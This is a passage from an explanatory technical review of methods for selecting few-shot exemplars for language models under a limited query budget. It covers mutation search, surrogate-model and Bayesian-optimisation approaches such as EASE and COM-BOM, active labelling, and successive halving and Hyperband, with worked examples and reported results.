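Three successful swaps have replaced the whole starting set. But the rise from 65% to 70% is a difference of only one question, so the gain in evaluation 5 may have been luck. D seems valuable, since the score fell by 20 points without it in evaluation 6, but the algorithm keeps no record of failures and could remove D again on the next try.

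Wan and colleagues score eight random sets in a batch, then make eight mutants of the best one, each with one exemplar swapped. They repeat this with the best set so far until they have run four generations, counting the random one, which takes 4 × 8 = 32 prompt evaluations. The eight evaluations in a generation can run in parallel, so the search takes four sequential rounds instead of 32. But the final set can be at most three swaps away from one of the random sets, whereas making one mutant at a time would allow up to 31 successive swaps on the same budget.

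Neither version has a step that changes only the order of the exemplars, so a good set in a bad order may lose to a weaker set and be discarded. A mutation that swaps two exemplars would be easy to add, and with five exemplars there are only ten possible swaps.

### When small changes beat fresh draws

Mutation samples the possible sets less broadly than random search does. In Wan and colleagues' version, only the first eight sets are drawn at random, and they have a 34% chance of including a top-5% set, compared with 81% for 32 random draws. The other 24 evaluations, which test mutations, are more useful than random draws only if the neighbours of a good set tend to be better than sets drawn from the whole pool.

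They are better when good sets share members. Suppose that 20 of the 100 examples in a pool are good, that each good exemplar raises the score by the same amount, and that neither order nor noise matters. A random draw of five consists entirely of good exemplars about once in

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 4,856 draws,

so 165 draws have about a 3% chance of finding such a set.

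A mutation search starts, on average, with one good exemplar. To reach two, it has to remove one of the four others, with probability 4/5, and pick one of the 19 good examples among the 95 unused ones, with probability 19/95. Each try has a 16% chance of doing both, so this step takes about six tries. Reaching three, four and five good exemplars takes about 9, 14 and 30 more tries, because fewer weak exemplars remain to replace and fewer good ones remain unused. The total is about 59 mutations, well within a budget of 165. Even with 32 evaluations, the search would typically reach four good exemplars, whereas 32 random draws have only a 16% chance of including a set with four or more.

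Mutation loses its advantage if exemplars help only in combination. Suppose the score rises only when two particular examples are both in the prompt. If the current set contains neither, no single swap improves the score, so a search that accepts only improvements never gets closer to the pair. Each random draw has a 1 in 495 chance of including both examples, so random search has a 28% chance of finding the pair in 165 draws.

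One of Wu and colleagues' tasks has a somewhat similar structure. The model has to infer the rule y = −4x + 6 from pairs of numbers, but the researchers replaced some of the outputs with ones that follow y = 5x − 8. One correct pair among four wrong ones does not determine the right line, so adding it may bring no gain. With 90% of the pool corrupted, mutation reached 8.3% and random search 15.0%. This fits the explanation, but on 20 questions the difference is little more than one correct answer.

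Other local search methods are designed to escape such dead ends. *ReflectivePrompt* (2025) describes earlier work that applied several of them to prompts, including simulated annealing and tabu search. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but less often as the search goes on. Tabu search keeps a list of recent moves or candidates and avoids repeating them. Either method could keep one member of a useful pair long enough to find the other, but would need more evaluations.

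Noise in the scores is another difficulty. Random search uses the scores only once, to pick the winner, whereas mutation uses them at every step to choose which set to modify. Suppose a set with a true accuracy of 65% scores 75% on 20 questions by luck and becomes the current best. If luck affects each set's score independently, a set with a true accuracy of 70% has only a 24% chance of beating that score, so the search will probably reject it and keep modifying the weaker set.

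Research on the automatic design of neural networks supports this. In *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, White, Nolen and Savani (2020) found that simple hill climbing, which moves to a neighbour whenever it scores better, was a strong baseline. When they reduced the noise in the scores to a minimum, hill climbing outperformed many leading methods, and there were far fewer dead ends where it could get stuck. Exemplar sets may behave differently, but the result suggests that precise scoring helps mutation more than a few extra candidates would.

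### Rewriting the exemplars

Wan and colleagues call their own mutation method elementary and suggest also having a language model paraphrase the selected exemplars. More elaborate evolutionary methods let a language model rewrite the whole prompt, so the search is no longer limited to the candidate pool.

*PhaseEvo* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) evolves the instruction and the exemplars together as one text. A language model first writes prompts that could have produced the answers in a set of question-answer pairs, and these prompts may include new examples. Next, the model reviews a prompt's errors and suggests improvements in one call, then rewrites the prompt accordingly in another. The search then combines prompts to escape local optima and finishes by paraphrasing the best ones.

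Cui and colleagues choose which prompts to combine by comparing the prompts' results instead of their wording. They record each prompt's answers as a row of ones (correct) and zeros (incorrect) and count the positions where two rows differ. A prompt with the results 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 differs in four places from one with 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, so the two succeed on mostly different questions and may have complementary strengths. This comparison requires no extra model calls because the answers have already been scored during the search.

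Rewriting an example can damage its text, whereas swapping always puts another intact pool example into the prompt. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) warns that when a smaller language model edits entire prompts, the changes are often destructive and the results unusable. Selection removes these failures, but only after each has used an evaluation. An invented example may also contain a wrong answer, since no human has labeled it.

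Evolutionary search can also need a much larger budget. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes Promptbreeder as evolving both the task prompts and the instructions for mutating them. Promptbreeder can also change the exemplars, but Wan and colleagues point out that it does so at random, without using validation scores to choose among them. They add that it often needs hundreds of prompt evaluations to converge. An evaluator with a budget of 32 would have to stop it long before then.

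## How can a search learn from the scores it has already seen?

Some search methods keep the score of every exemplar set they try and use all of these scores to choose the next set. Random search and mutation don't use the scores of sets that failed.

Researchers call such methods "active", but the word has two meanings in this field. It can mean that the search chooses which prompt to test next, where each test uses up queries to the model. It can also refer to what is usually called active learning, where a researcher chooses which items from a large store of unlabelled text a person should label, and each label takes human work.

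### Influence scores

A simple way to use the record is to credit each example with the results of the sets it belonged to. Wu and colleagues took such a measure, the influence score, from a 2023 paper by Nguyen and Wong. The influence of an example e is

I(e) = (average score of tested sets that contain e) − (average score of tested sets that do not).

The invented mutation run with ten examples, A to J, illustrates the arithmetic. Five of its eight sets contained D and scored 65%, 55%, 70%, 60% and 80%, an average of 66%. The three sets without D scored 50%, 45% and 50%, an average of 48.3%. D's influence is the difference, 17.7 points. The same calculation gives 23.6 for I and 11.7 for A. It gives −10.8 for B, even though the mutation search kept B in its best set until the last step.

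The figure for example I is suspect because it comes from only one set. That set also included A and D, which were already doing well, so the figure partly reflects their contribution. Random draws reduce this problem by giving every example a variety of partners. Wu and colleagues therefore computed influence from randomly drawn sets, combined the most influential examples in one prompt, and tested that prompt at the end.

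With a small budget, each example appears in only a few of the scored sets. If a search scores 165 random sets of five from a pool of 100, each example appears in about eight. If the scores of sets have a standard deviation of ten points, an average over eight of them has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Even if no example mattered, the top five of the 100 would typically have estimated influences above 5.7 points by chance.

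Influence also treats a prompt as a sum of separate contributions, so it ignores the order of the examples. It undervalues pairs of examples that help only together, because most sets containing one lack the other.

### Building a prompt by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of choices by rewarding good outcomes. *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Feng and Tan, 2022) applies it to choosing exemplars. Here, the state is the list of exemplars already in the prompt, and an action adds one more. The reward can be the validation score of the finished prompt, or the change in score after each addition. The program learns a policy from many attempts, which is a rule that gives the next action for any state.

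Each attempt, called an episode, builds one prompt by choosing five examples. A single reward at the end doesn't show which of those choices earned it. Scoring the prompt after every addition would show this, but each episode would then take five prompt evaluations, so a budget of 165 evaluations would cover only 33 episodes. A pool of 100 examples allows 9,900 different states after two choices, so the policy would have to generalise from a few dozen episodes to thousands of states that were not in them.

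Wu and colleagues limited the number of episodes to fit their budget of 165 evaluations, and they attribute the method's weak results to its need for a lot of data. Its instability is consistent with that explanation. On English-to-German translation, its average over three runs had a standard error of 13 points, while every other method's was zero.

### How EASE predicts the score of an untried set

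Wu and colleagues designed their own method, EASE (Efficient ordering-aware Automated Selection of Exemplars), around a surrogate model. This is a cheap predictor, trained on the scores seen so far, of how an untried set would score. The search runs as follows:

1. Score some randomly drawn ordered sets on the validation questions.
2. Train a small neural network on all the scores so far.
3. Draw 50,000 ordered sets at random and keep those that best match the validation questions.
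4. Use the network to compute a priority for each remaining set.
5. Score the set with the highest priority on the model, add the result to the record, and return to step 2.
6. When the budget runs out, return the set with the highest validation score.

The network can't take text as input, so EASE first joins the exemplars in a set into one passage and passes it through a sentence encoder. The resulting embedding, h(E), depends on both the content and the order of the exemplars. The network, m, predicts a score from this embedding. Training minimises the average squared difference between its predictions and the scores the language model obtained.

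Always testing the set with the highest prediction would be risky, because a network trained on a few dozen scores can be badly wrong about sets unlike those it has seen. EASE therefore uses an upper-confidence rule:

priority(E) = m(h(E)) + ν · σ(h(E)).

Here σ is the network's uncertainty about the set, and ν is the weight given to that uncertainty. Suppose one set has a predicted score of 70% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 66% with an uncertainty of 8. With ν = 1 their priorities are 72 and 74, so the search tests the second, more uncertain set. With ν = 0.01 they are 70.02 and 66.08, so it tests the first. Rules of this type are bandit algorithms. Some bandit algorithms allocate model calls one at a time, but EASE runs a full prompt evaluation for every set it chooses.

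The filter in step 3 uses optimal transport, a measure of how closely one collection of texts matches another. It needs only the embeddings of single examples, which EASE computes once and reuses. Embedding whole sets is the slow part, and the filter limits this to the sets most relevant to the task. On one task with long inputs, the filter cut the time for each round of 50,000 candidates from 217 seconds to 15. Over 165 rounds, that would reduce the total from ten hours to about 42 minutes.

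Drawing so many candidates lets the search consider far more sets than it can test. Over 165 rounds it considers about eight million, or 0.09% of the nine billion ordered sets of five in a pool of 100. If 90 of the 100 examples have wrong labels, a random set of five has a 0.66% chance of containing three or more correct ones. Random search would draw about one such set on average with its whole budget, while EASE would have around 330 to choose from in every round, provided that its filter and network can identify them.

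### Which parts of EASE matter

Wu and colleagues tested the parts separately on four tasks, each with six proportions of mislabelled examples in the pool, from none to 90%. Two tasks were the number rule and the pig Latin variant. The other two were classification tasks with altered labels, such as film reviews with reversed sentiment labels. The validation accuracies below are averages over the 24 conditions.

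| Version | Average validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Optimal transport alone | 28.1% |
| Network and upper-confidence rule, no filter | 54.8% |
| Filter and network, with an embedding that ignores order | 59.3% |
| Full EASE | 61.1% |

So most of the benefit comes from learning from scores. The first row may exaggerate the contrast, because its figures come from the optimal-transport baseline, which may have picked the sets least like the validation questions.

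The filter added 6.3 points on average. It helped most on the number rule when 90% of the pool was mislabelled, raising accuracy from 28.3% to 53.3%. This is probably because the exemplars' embeddings include their answers, so a set with wrong answers may look less like the correctly labelled validation examples.

Taking the order of examples into account added only 1.8 points to EASE's validation score. A version that needs less compute averages the embeddings of the individual examples, so it cannot distinguish the 120 possible orders of a set. It matched the full method in six conditions and beat it in five. On unseen questions, the filter added 3.8 points and accounting for order added 2.7. Each validation score comes from 20 questions and three runs, so only averages over many conditions deserve much trust.

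The best value of ν was very small. On the pig Latin task, ν = 0.01 gave an average of 74.4%, compared with 73.1% for no exploration and 70.0% for ν = 1. EASE needs little extra exploration from its upper-confidence rule because it draws 50,000 new candidates in every round, which already takes it to unfamiliar sets. When Wu and colleagues fixed the list at 1,000 candidates, ν = 1 did better, scoring 62.2% compared with 54.2% for no exploration. An evaluator with a short, fixed list of candidates therefore needs the uncertainty term much more than EASE does.

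Other changes had mixed effects:

- Raising the budget from 165 to 500 prompt evaluations added three points on average over four tasks with 10% mislabelled examples. That is a small return for three times the cost.
- Replacing the sentence encoder, MPNet, with another one, MiniLM, lowered the average on the same tasks from 63.3% to 59.2%.
- With a pool of 100,000 news items, EASE reached 50.0% by itself and 65.0% when a similarity search first reduced the pool.
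- Searching over instructions along with exemplars raised accuracy from 53.3% to 100% on a task about the second letter of a word, but lowered it from 73.3% to 45.0% on the number rule.

Wu and colleagues also tried skipping the search by showing GPT the whole pool and asking it to pick the five best examples. Choosing examples by reading them evidently worked much worse than testing them, as EASE does. On the number rule with 10% mislabelled examples, GPT's choice scored 35.0%, compared with 73.3% for EASE. On news topics with shifted labels, it scored 10.0%, compared with 51.7%.

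### Gaussian processes

A search may have only 30 scores to learn from, which is usually too few for a neural network. A Gaussian process is a common alternative. It predicts the score of an untried set from the scores of similar sets, with an uncertainty that grows as the tested sets become less similar to the untried one. A search that uses such a predictor to choose each test is called Bayesian optimisation.

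Luo and Deshwal (2025), in *COM-BOM*, describe a set by a row of 32 ones and zeros, one for each example in the pool, with a one for every example in the prompt. The number of exemplars can vary, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible sets. The similarity of two sets z and z′ is

k(z, z′) = exp( − Σ 1/ℓⱼ ), summing over the examples j that are in one set but not the other.

The search learns a value ℓⱼ for each example. A large ℓⱼ means that adding or removing the example hardly changes the score.

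Suppose the average score is 50%, one tested set scored 60% without noise, and an untried set differs from it by one example. If ℓ = 2 for that example, the similarity is exp(−0.5) = 0.61. The process then predicts 50 + 0.61 × 10 = 56.1% and keeps 79% of its original uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation. If ℓ = 20, the similarity is 0.95, the prediction is 59.5%, and only 31% of the uncertainty remains. A single evaluation can therefore provide a lot of information about neighbouring sets once the search has identified which examples matter.

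Unlike an embedding, the rows of ones and zeros contain no information about the texts, so the process cannot predict that two nearly identical texts will have similar effects. The rows also omit the order of the exemplars, which Luo and Deshwal leave to future work.

### Searching for accuracy and calibration together

Luo and Deshwal look for exemplar sets that make the model's answers correct and its confidence reliable. They measure confidence from text replies alone, by having the model answer each question 16 times and taking the share of replies that give the most common answer. If 12 of the 16 replies are "C", the answer is C with a confidence of 75%.

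Expected calibration error (ECE) then sorts the questions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of questions. Suppose the model is 90% confident on 60 questions and gets 75% right, and is 50% confident on 40 others and gets 45% right. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

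A set of exemplars that raises accuracy may worsen calibration, so there may be no single best set. Luo and Deshwal look for the Pareto front, the sets that no other set beats on one measure without losing on the other. They judge a front by the area of outcomes that its members match or beat. A set with 40% accuracy and 30% expected calibration error (ECE) covers an area of 0.40 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.28. Adding a set with 45% accuracy and 40% ECE extends the area by 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. Adding a set with 38% accuracy and 35% ECE doesn't extend it, because the first set is better on both measures.

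COM-BOM uses one Gaussian process to predict accuracy and another to predict ECE. At each step it tests the exemplar set with the largest expected gain in area, allowing for noise in the scores. It looks for this set only among the neighbours of a good one, by hill climbing on the predictions, which requires no calls to the language model. On computer science questions, removing either the noise allowance or the restriction to neighbours worsened the trade-offs between accuracy and ECE.

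They tried the method on 13 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, with 200 prompt evaluations per search. The table gives averages on test questions.

| Method | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B ECE | Llama-3.3-70B accuracy | Llama-3.3-70B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 exemplars | 44.6% | 28.1 | 48.7% | 28.0 |
| Random search | 43.4% | 29.9 | 48.9% | 29.5 |
| Hill climbing | 44.2% | 27.7 | 49.4% | 27.6 |
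| COM-BOM | 45.3% | 25.2 | 51.1% | 25.3 |

COM-BOM beats random search by about two points of accuracy and lowers ECE by four to five points. Using all 32 exemplars, which needs no search, comes within 0.8 points of COM-BOM's accuracy on the smaller model. An ECE of 25 means the model's confidence is still far from its accuracy. On health questions, optimising accuracy alone tended to harm calibration, and optimising ECE alone gave better trade-offs.

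Luo and Deshwal describe the method as needing a minimal number of model calls, which is hard to square with their settings. The math search used 659 validation questions, so it needed

200 prompt evaluations × 659 questions × 16 replies ≈ 2.1 million replies,

over 600 times as many as the 3,300 in Wu and colleagues' searches. The method makes economical use of prompt evaluations, but each of those evaluations is very expensive.

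### Putting knowledge of the task into the search

A surrogate can only rank the candidates it is given, so proposing good candidates can matter as much as predicting their scores well. Chu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, developed GUIDE, a search for exemplars that help GPT-4o-mini grade students' answers. They expected most errors to fall between neighbouring grades, so GUIDE looks for "boundary pairs", two answers with similar embeddings but neighbouring grades. It proposes new sets by adding the partner of an exemplar already in the prompt or by replacing that exemplar with its partner, and it mixes in some random sets.

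A Gaussian process ranks the proposals by expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, counting any shortfall as zero. If the best score is 70%, a candidate predicted to score 71% with an uncertainty of one point has an expected improvement of 1.08 points. A candidate predicted to score 68% with an uncertainty of six points has an expected improvement of 1.53 points, so the search tests it first. Its predicted score is lower, but it has a better chance of a large gain.

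Chu and colleagues ran five rounds of 32 prompt evaluations. After each of the first four rounds, GPT-4o-mini wrote new explanations of why each exemplar's answer deserved its grade rather than the one above or below. A search typically cost $5 to $8 for each item graded.

Like GUIDE, the earlier method BRIDGE alternates Bayesian optimisation with writing new exemplars. GUIDE was 80% accurate on chemistry answers and 71% on a test of teachers' knowledge, compared with 76% and 66% for BRIDGE. On a physics dataset with two grades, GUIDE cut the error rate from 19% to 8%. The chemistry gap is only five or six answers across four small test sets. GUIDE also differs from BRIDGE in its proposals, objective and explanations, so the gain can't be attributed to the surrogate.

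### Predicting success on a single question

EASE, COM-BOM and GUIDE all reduce a prompt evaluation to a summary score, which discards the results showing whether a particular exemplar set worked on a particular question. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains predictors on these individual results.

The DiSP method first tries 20 random exemplar sets on every training question and records how often the model succeeds. It then sorts the questions into four levels of difficulty, with boundaries at success rates of 75%, 30% and 10%. A small language model learns to predict the level from the question alone. For each level except the hardest, DiSP also trains a judge, which predicts whether a given exemplar set will work for a given question.

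When a new question arrives, DiSP draws random sets until the judge accepts one, up to a limit of 10, 20 or 30 draws depending on the level. It calls the model under test only once, after this search. If random sets succeed on a question 10% of the time, 30 draws have a 1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96% chance of including at least one that works, though the judge still has to identify it.

On five classification tasks, DiSP averaged 77.6% with Llama 3-8B, compared with 73.3% for a random set and 74.8% for BM25 retrieval. With Qwen 2.5-7B, the figures were 82.9%, 77.8% and 80.5%. Training and testing DiSP took 6.8 minutes of computing on average, compared with 158 minutes for the slowest other method.

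The trials also showed how much choosing exemplars could improve results. On SST-2, a two-way film-review task, random sets nearly always worked for 94% of the test questions with Llama 3-8B. On SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment, 38% of the questions fell into the hardest level, where random sets succeeded 1.4% of the time. A better way of picking among random sets can do little for either group of questions.

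DiSP attaches a warning label to questions on which it predicts random exemplars will fail. Of the questions it flagged, 88% belonged to the hardest level. But it flagged only 2.2% of all questions, while the hardest level made up between 4% and 41%, depending on the task and model, so the lack of a warning is weak evidence that a question is easier.

An evaluator of a closed model could use only part of this design. Wang and colleagues took the model's answer from the probabilities of the possible labels, and the judge for the third level uses the model's internal activations. Text replies and an outside encoder could replace these, with an unknown loss of accuracy. DiSP also gives each question its own set of exemplars and needs 20,000 model calls for every 1,000 training questions, so it is better suited to a system that will answer many questions than to a one-off capability test.

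### Choosing which examples to label

All these searches assume a pool of labelled examples. A new task may have no labels, so someone must decide which examples are worth labelling by hand. Three criteria are common for this choice.

Uncertainty sampling selects examples the model is unsure about. With black-box access, a researcher can estimate this uncertainty by asking the same question several times and measuring how much the answers vary. Such examples may teach the model something, but they can also be ambiguous and hard for a human to label. Diversity sampling spreads the labels over the range of the data, but may use some of them on unrepresentative examples.

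Similarity-based selection chooses examples close to the questions the model will face. Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023) studied active learning in a setting where the researcher picks and labels examples separately for each question. With 15 exemplars per question, 500 questions could require up to 7,500 labels, though in practice many questions would share exemplars.

Malik, Pande and Majumder (2025), in *IclForge*, combine several criteria and judge examples as a group. They start with a small labelled seed set and a large unlabelled collection, and reduce the collection to a few thousand varied examples. The model predicts a label for each of these. An evolutionary search creates 128 candidate batches of 50, favouring uncertain examples, and improves the batches over 24 generations by recombination and mutation.

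To score a batch, the search treats the guessed labels as correct, uses the batch as the exemplar pool, and measures how well the model answers the questions that people have already labelled. The score is higher if the model uses the batch's examples evenly, since labelling an example that is never retrieved is wasted effort. People then label the best batch. Those labels join the seed set, so the search scores the next batch on more questions.

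Malik and colleagues compared the methods on four models, including Claude 3 Haiku, with 250 new labels. The table shows their macro F1 scores, averaged over three public classification datasets. Macro F1 resembles accuracy but gives every class equal weight.

| Examples labelled | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Seed set only | 82.8 |
| 250 at random | 87.8 |
| 250 by diversity (MaxHerding) | 88.4 |
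| 250 by position in a similarity graph (Ideal) | 88.8 |
| 250 by IclForge | 90.1 |
| The whole collection | 92.1 |

Labelling 250 randomly chosen examples achieved more than half of the gain from labelling everything. Choosing examples for diversity alone added about half a point to that, and IclForge added 2.3 points. Malik and colleagues report that in several cases Ideal, which favours examples with many close neighbours, needed two to four times as many labels to match IclForge.

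With 256 labels in total, batches of 64 worked best. A single batch of 256 did worse because the search had to evaluate the whole batch using only the small seed set.

Most of these experiments retrieved 15 exemplars for each question, but Malik and colleagues also tested rules that can supply a fixed set. On news topics, Phi-4-mini, a small open model, scored 79.5 with exemplars taken from the centres of clusters in the labelled pool, compared with 81.2 with ordinary retrieval. The labels are therefore still useful to an evaluator who wants a single prompt, though the score is modestly lower.

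A labelling budget limits human judgements, whereas a query budget limits calls to the model, and a method can reduce one by using much more of the other. IclForge runs 24 generations in each of five labelling rounds and evaluates 128 batches per generation. Even without the questions in the seed set, that comes to about 1.5 million model calls for 250 labels. Suppose a call costs a tenth of a cent, and IclForge's 250 labels are as useful as 500 chosen another way. The search then costs about $1,500 and saves 250 labels, or $6 per label saved. That is worth paying if a medical specialist has to write the labels, but not if anyone can sort the texts in a few seconds.

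The validation and test questions need labeled answers too, so an evaluator with 300 labels in total has to divide them among the pool, the validation set and the test set. A pool of 250 would leave 50, perhaps 20 for validation and 30 for the test, and scores from so few questions would be too coarse for any search strategy to make up for.

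## Should the budget go on more candidates or on more careful scoring?

A search with B model calls can score B/s candidates on s questions each. Asking more questions makes each score more reliable but leaves fewer candidates to choose from. The standard error of a score is its typical distance from the accuracy the candidate would reach over unlimited questions. It equals

σ / √s,

where σ is the standard deviation of the results on single questions. If every answer is simply right or wrong, a candidate with true accuracy p has σ = √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 at an accuracy of 50%, its highest value, and 0.48 at 64%.

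### What 250 model calls can buy

With a budget of 250 model calls and σ = 0.48, the search can score 25 candidates on ten questions each, with a standard error of 15.2 percentage points per candidate. Using 25 questions per candidate reduces the standard error to 9.6 points but limits the search to ten candidates.

Both scores are coarse. Suppose two exemplar sets differ by ten points in true accuracy, and each answers its own random sample of questions. The worse set scores higher about 32% of the time with ten questions each, and 23% of the time with 25. Reducing that risk to 5% takes about 125 questions per set, so comparing two sets would use the whole budget.

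The best split depends on how much the candidates differ. If their true accuracies follow a bell curve with standard deviation d, and luck affects each score independently, then picking the top scorer beats picking at random by an average of

m(n) · d² / √(d² + σ²/s).

Here n is the number of candidates, and m(n) is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws and 1.97 for 25.

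| Questions per candidate | Candidates | Standard error | Gain if d = 2 points | Gain if d = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 21.5 points | 0.4 points | 9.5 points |
| 10 | 25 | 15.2 points | 0.5 points | 10.8 points |
| 25 | 10 | 9.6 points | 0.6 points | 11.1 points |
| 50 | 5 | 6.8 points | 0.7 points | 9.6 points |

When candidates differ by only two points, close to the average that Li and colleagues measured, none of these splits gains even one point, because the budget is too small to detect such differences. When candidates differ by ten points, scoring each one on 10 or 25 questions works about equally well, and the more extreme splits do worse by more than a point.

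In every row of the table, all candidates get the same number of questions, which is wasteful. Schneider and colleagues rescored 250 prompts for Llama 3 8B on random samples of GSM8K questions. With ten questions, and to some extent even with 100, the prompt that scored best could be far from the best on the test set. They conclude that a few questions are enough to recognise a poor prompt, but that it takes many more to tell good prompts apart.

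### Best-arm identification and successive halving

Statisticians study this problem as best-arm identification. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player faces several machines with unknown average payouts and must identify the one with the highest average in a limited number of pulls. Shi and colleagues apply this to prompts by treating each candidate as an arm, each model call as a pull, and the score of the reply as the payout.

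Shi and colleagues argue that upper-confidence rules, such as the one in EASE, are a poor fit for this search because they were designed to maximise total winnings. In the usual bandit problem, the player wants to win as much as possible along the way and so keeps returning to the machine that looks best, but an evaluator doesn't care how many questions the model gets right during the search.

Successive halving is a simple method for naming the best arm:

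1. Divide the budget equally among the rounds. The number of rounds is the number of halvings needed to get down to one candidate.
2. In each round, divide the calls equally among the remaining candidates.
3. Drop the half with the lower average scores.
4. Repeat until one candidate is left.

In a hypothetical run with eight exemplar sets and 240 model calls, halving the sets down to one takes three rounds, so each round gets 80 calls. Each of the eight sets gets ten questions in round one, each of the four survivors gets 20 more in round two, and each of the two finalists gets 40 more in round three.

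| Set | Correct after 10 questions | Correct after 30 | Correct after 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 20 | 45 (64%) |
| B | 4 | – | – |
| C | 6 | 21 | 50 (71%) |
| D | 5 | – | – |
| E | 8 | 18 | – |
| F | 3 | – | – |
| G | 6 | 17 | – |
| H | 5 | – | – |

Set E led after ten questions but dropped out in the next round, and set C won after starting in a tie for third place. An even split would have given every set 30 questions. Halving gave the finalists 70, which cut the standard error of their scores from 8.8 points to 5.7.

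The main risk is that the first round eliminates a good set by chance. A set with a true accuracy of 70% has a 15% chance of scoring five or lower out of ten, which would have eliminated it in this run.

### Choosing four exemplars with 100 model calls

Shi and colleagues mostly used TRIPLE, their family of methods, to select instructions, but they also used it to choose four exemplars from a pool of 50 with only 100 calls to GPT-3.5. This is too few calls to compare many complete sets, so TRIPLE tests each example as the only exemplar in a prompt. This assumes that an example that helps by itself will also help alongside others.

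One version looks for the four best examples in the whole pool. Another divides the pool into four clusters by embedding and looks for the best example in each, to keep the exemplars varied. Both decide whether to keep or drop one example at a time and spend the remaining calls on the undecided ones. With 100 calls, these decisions are very rough. By the published formula, the whole-pool version decides on nearly 40 of the 50 examples after testing each on a single question.

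The table averages the results over 12 tasks. The baselines are four random examples and an even split of two questions per example.

| Selection rule | Average score | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.2% | 3.75 |
| Even split | 72.3% | 2.83 |
| Elimination within clusters | 72.2% | 2.08 |
| Elimination over the whole pool | 75.4% | 1.33 |

Testing each exemplar on just two questions added six points, though over half of the gain came from one task about rhymes, where the score rose from 41% to 82%. Elimination over the whole pool added three more points. The cluster version ranked better than the even split, but its average score was no higher. None of these rules can find exemplars that help only in combination, or choose their order.

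### A shortlist of challengers

*Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V and colleagues, 2025) presents CASE, a method that tests whole sets of five exemplars. CASE divides the training examples into five clusters and builds each set from one example per cluster. A linear predictor estimates a set's score by multiplying each exemplar's average similarity to the validation questions by a learned weight and summing the results.

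CASE keeps a top ten and a shortlist of five challengers. Each round has five steps:

1. If the best challenger has a higher predicted score than the weakest set in the top ten, swap them.
2. Draw five new sets at random, and keep the five most promising of the old and new challengers.
3. Find the top-ten set and the challenger whose relative ranking is most in doubt.
4. Among all 15 sets, choose the one whose result would do most to resolve that doubt, and test it on 20 validation questions.
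5. Update the weights in the predictor.

The search stops when no challenger could plausibly beat a top-ten set by more than a small margin. It uses its calls on close comparisons and never tests most of the sets it predicts will be poor.

On GSM8K, CASE used 480 model calls, or 24 prompt evaluations, while EXPLORA, an earlier method from the same group, used 3,619. On TabMWP, a set of math problems about tables, CASE used 1,420 calls and EXPLORA used 9,986. But on the algebra problems of AquaRat, CASE used slightly more calls than EXPLORA. EXPLORA always stops after ten rounds, whereas CASE runs until it reaches the required confidence level. An evaluator therefore can't know in advance how many calls CASE will need, and might have to stop it early to stay within a hard limit.

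The savings did not reduce accuracy. On five reasoning datasets, GPT-3.5 averaged 72.5% with exemplars from CASE, 71.9% with those from EXPLORA and 61.6% with random ones. Purohit and colleagues also tried scoring each candidate set once and picking the best, which averaged 68.5%. Fitting the linear predictor once instead of in repeated rounds gave 65.5%.

CASE chose these exemplars by testing them on Mistral-7B, a small open model, so its search made no calls to GPT-3.5. Good exemplar sets carried over between models here, although Lu and colleagues found that good orders did not. An evaluator could use a cheap model to shorten the list of sets, then use the closed model's query budget to test the remaining sets and the order of their exemplars.

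Testing a set of exemplars again on the same 20 questions averages out randomness in the model's replies. But those questions may happen to suit the set, and only new ones reduce that source of error.

### Hyperband

In successive halving, the user only has to choose how many candidates to start with. A large starting set leaves few questions for each candidate in the first round, but a small one may leave out the best candidate. Hyperband runs successive halving several times with different starting numbers, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice. Schneider and colleagues give a schedule for 80 validation questions. The model calls in the table are counted on the assumption that a prompt's earlier answers are kept when it advances, so the model only has to answer the additional questions.

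| Run | Prompts and questions in each round | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 on 10, 4 on 20, 2 on 40, 1 on 80 | 200 |
| 2 | 6 on 20, 3 on 40, 1 on 80 | 220 |
| 3 | 4 on 40, 2 on 80 | 240 |
| 4 | 4 on 80 | 320 |

The four runs test 22 prompts with 980 model calls, whereas scoring all 22 on all 80 questions would take 1,760. Within a round, every prompt is scored on the same questions, so none benefits from an easier sample. Only prompts scored on all 80 questions are eligible for the final choice, because otherwise a prompt with a lucky score on ten could win.

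HbBoPs, proposed by Schneider and colleagues, combines Hyperband with a Gaussian process that suggests which prompts to try. The Gaussian process uses separate embeddings for the instruction and the exemplars, and it learns from the scores based on the most questions, provided there are at least four such scores.

They tested it on ten tasks with Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each task they combined five instructions with 50 ordered exemplar sets to make 250 prompts. The budget was the number of model calls needed to evaluate 25 prompts in full, so random search could test only a tenth of the prompts. The table gives the selected prompt's error on test questions, scaled so that 0 is the best of the 250 prompts and 1 is the worst.

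| Method | Normalised test error |
|---|---|
| Random search | 0.214 |
| EASE | 0.195 |
| Best method using only full evaluations | 0.185 |
| Successive halving (TRIPLE) | 0.159 |
| HbBoPs | 0.150 |

Successive halving, which makes no predictions, beat every method that scored each prompt in full, including those that used a surrogate model. But EASE had to choose from a fixed list of 250 prompts in this comparison, so it could not draw its usual 50,000 new candidates each round.

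HbBoPs had a lower final test error than successive halving, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its advantage was clearer after a quarter of the budget, when its error was 24% lower.

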